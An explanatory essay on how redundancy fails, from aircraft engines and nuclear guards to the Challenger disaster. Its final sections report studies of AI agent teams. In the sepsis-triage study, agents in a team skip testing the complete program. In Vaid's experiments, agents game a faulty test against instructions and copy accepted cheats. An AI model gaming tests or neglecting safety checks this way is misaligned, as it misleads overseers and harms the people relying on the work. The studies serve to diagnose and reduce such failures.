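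### An extra engine can also explode

More engines do not always make an aircraft safer. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still worked, but debris had cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the controls.

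In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes these two kinds of related failure. Volcanic ash is an external cause that affects several components at once, whereas in the DC-10 one component's failure damaged others. The difference matters when engineers decide how many components to add, because an extra engine does not make volcanic ash more likely but does increase the chance that an engine will explode.

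Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. As long as no engine explodes, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The engines fail independently. The table shows the resulting risk of losing the aircraft.

| Engines | An engine explodes | All engines stop without an explosion | Total risk |
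|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The second engine removes most of the risk that the aircraft will lose all power, but the third adds more risk than it removes. Although the numbers for real engines are very different, Boeing used the same kind of analysis to argue that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with more.

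### Why independence is hard to verify

Downer argues about aircraft hardware, as Butler and Finelli did about software, that testing cannot show that components fail independently at the failure rates regulators require. Engineers therefore usually give the components different designs, but then have to decide which differences matter.

Two engines with quite different parts may still both fail if they hit a 20-pound swan, because both sets of designers planned for birds of up to 4 pounds. Using different physical evidence should help more than using different parts. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation. Even then, violent shaking or moisture could damage all the instruments at once.

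There is no agreed measure of separation either. During the approval of the Boeing 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules about keeping redundant wiring apart. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process. Downer reports that two versions of the aircraft now exist as a result.

A redundant system also needs a device to detect a failure and switch to the backup. If engineers duplicate that device, they need another to choose between the two, and so on. Von Neumann's circuits had the same problem when a single majority element delivered the final answer. Aircraft designers often leave the choice to a pilot. Downer observes that, because regulators assess pilots separately, this can make it easier to prove the machine reliable without making flights safer.

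Airliners generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, and Downer does not conclude that redundancy fails. He attributes the accuracy of those predictions mostly to experience. New designs closely resemble earlier ones, whose performance regulators already know. When a technology is new or changes quickly, regulators lack such a record and have to rely much more on calculations that assume independence.

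### When people know there is a backup

An engine works no less hard because there is another on the opposite wing. People may. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this difference in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asks whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. He described three ways in which redundancy can backfire:

- **Common-mode error.** An added component can cause a failure that disables the others, as an exploding engine does. An added guard could be working for the attackers.
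- **Social shirking.** People who know that others have the same job may do less, because they expect the others to make up for it.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected may take greater risks, which can cancel the benefit of the protection.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's main example of overcompensation, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that cold weather would keep the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay, but they approved the launch after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

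Many people also blame pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and habits had made risky decisions seem normal. Both explanations are compatible with the backup having influenced the decision. One of the managers later gave direct evidence that it did, saying that they had answered the engineers' concern by assuming that the second ring would seal.

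The evidence for shirking among guards is much weaker. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's chance is zero. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this drop to zero comes from the formula. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value, the result is very different. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

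| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which column was closest to the truth. Bunn adds that extra guards may make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a larger force can put two people on every critical task so that no traitor can act alone. He proposes measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested have less reason to shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated such a force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but how strong the mechanism is in the simulation depends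 on the numbers the modeller chooses.

### Teams of agents that test less

AI agents are easier to study than guards, because researchers can run the same task many times with one agent or with a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

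The team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program did, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less. A model's gap on this task poorly predicted its gap on another, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

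To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to repair it.

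This fits Sagan's idea of shirking, but the agents were not necessarily lazy. Each programmer had instructions to build one part, and users usually want an agent to stay within its assignment. The programmers in the basic team could not send each other messages. Dividing the work was enough to leave no agent responsible for the complete program. The statistical analysis is also limited, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways and the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

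The researchers tested six ways of adding checks, and none reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. They tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. No part was finished until its reviewer approved it. They also tested each of these three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the complete system.

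Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the complete program and let it change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's average score by 26 points, although the effect was uneven on two of the models. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points without increasing testing, apparently by making the agents more cautious. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy, but on the news task the Opus 4.6 team still scored 8 points below a single agent.

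The lead was one of the original eight programmers, so the team was no larger than before. It needed someone with the authority to check the whole program more than it needed additional reviewers. The experiment does not show how much a lead would help elsewhere. The tasks were simulations with a built-in conflict between safety and cost, and the researchers chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had already found a gap there.

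### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

In Srinivasan's teams, the agents left a problem for others to deal with. Agents can also pass an error on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents to report a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to satisfy it, which counted as cheating.

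Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Teammates might cheat together because they had the same tempting problem, so Vaid also controlled what the record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Another experiment traced much of the initial 44% to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Even agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that sentence.

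Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the difference between models may depend on the version and the task.

In one experiment, cheating spread among the agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats (a false-accept rate of 0.6%). The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. The reviewer would probably have caught most of the copies as well, so the main harm would be wasted work. But an operator who looked only at the reviewer's error rate would not know that rejected submissions were making the generators worse. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

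### How contact creates shared errors

Suppose three agents solve the same problem and the majority decides. Each cheats 7% of the time when it works alone. If their errors are independent, the majority cheats 1.4% of the time. Now suppose the agents work one after another and each sees every earlier program, with any cheats marked as accepted. If an agent that sees a cheat copies it 94% of the time and otherwise cheats 7% of the time, the majority cheats 13.1% of the time, which is nine times as often as with independent agents and almost twice as often as a single agent.

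In the earlier voting experiments, models failed together because they found the same questions hard or had learned the same mistakes. These agents can fail together without a common weakness, because one agent's chance error becomes part of what the next agent reads. Cheating becomes more common overall and becomes concentrated in the same teams, where a vote cannot remove it.

Human double checks can lose their independence in the same way. When two nurses check the dose of a medicine, the second can calculate it from the prescription or look at the first nurse's figure and confirm it. Suppose the second nurse catches 95% of the first nurse's errors by calculating the dose separately. If seeing the first nurse's figure leads the second to accept it half the time without calculating, the false-accept rate rises from 5% to 52.5%, although both nurses are as skilled as before. Either kind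 of check can satisfy a rule that requires two signatures, and the signatures don't show which kind took place.

In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat had less effect on later cheating when less information passed from one task to the next. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% without one.

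But isolation would also keep out useful information. Vaid built networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. After four rounds, 30% of the other agents were cheating on the first problem. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure was 12%. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

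Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. These were controlled simulations, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they show how easily cheating can spread but not how often it starts in teams of agents that companies use.
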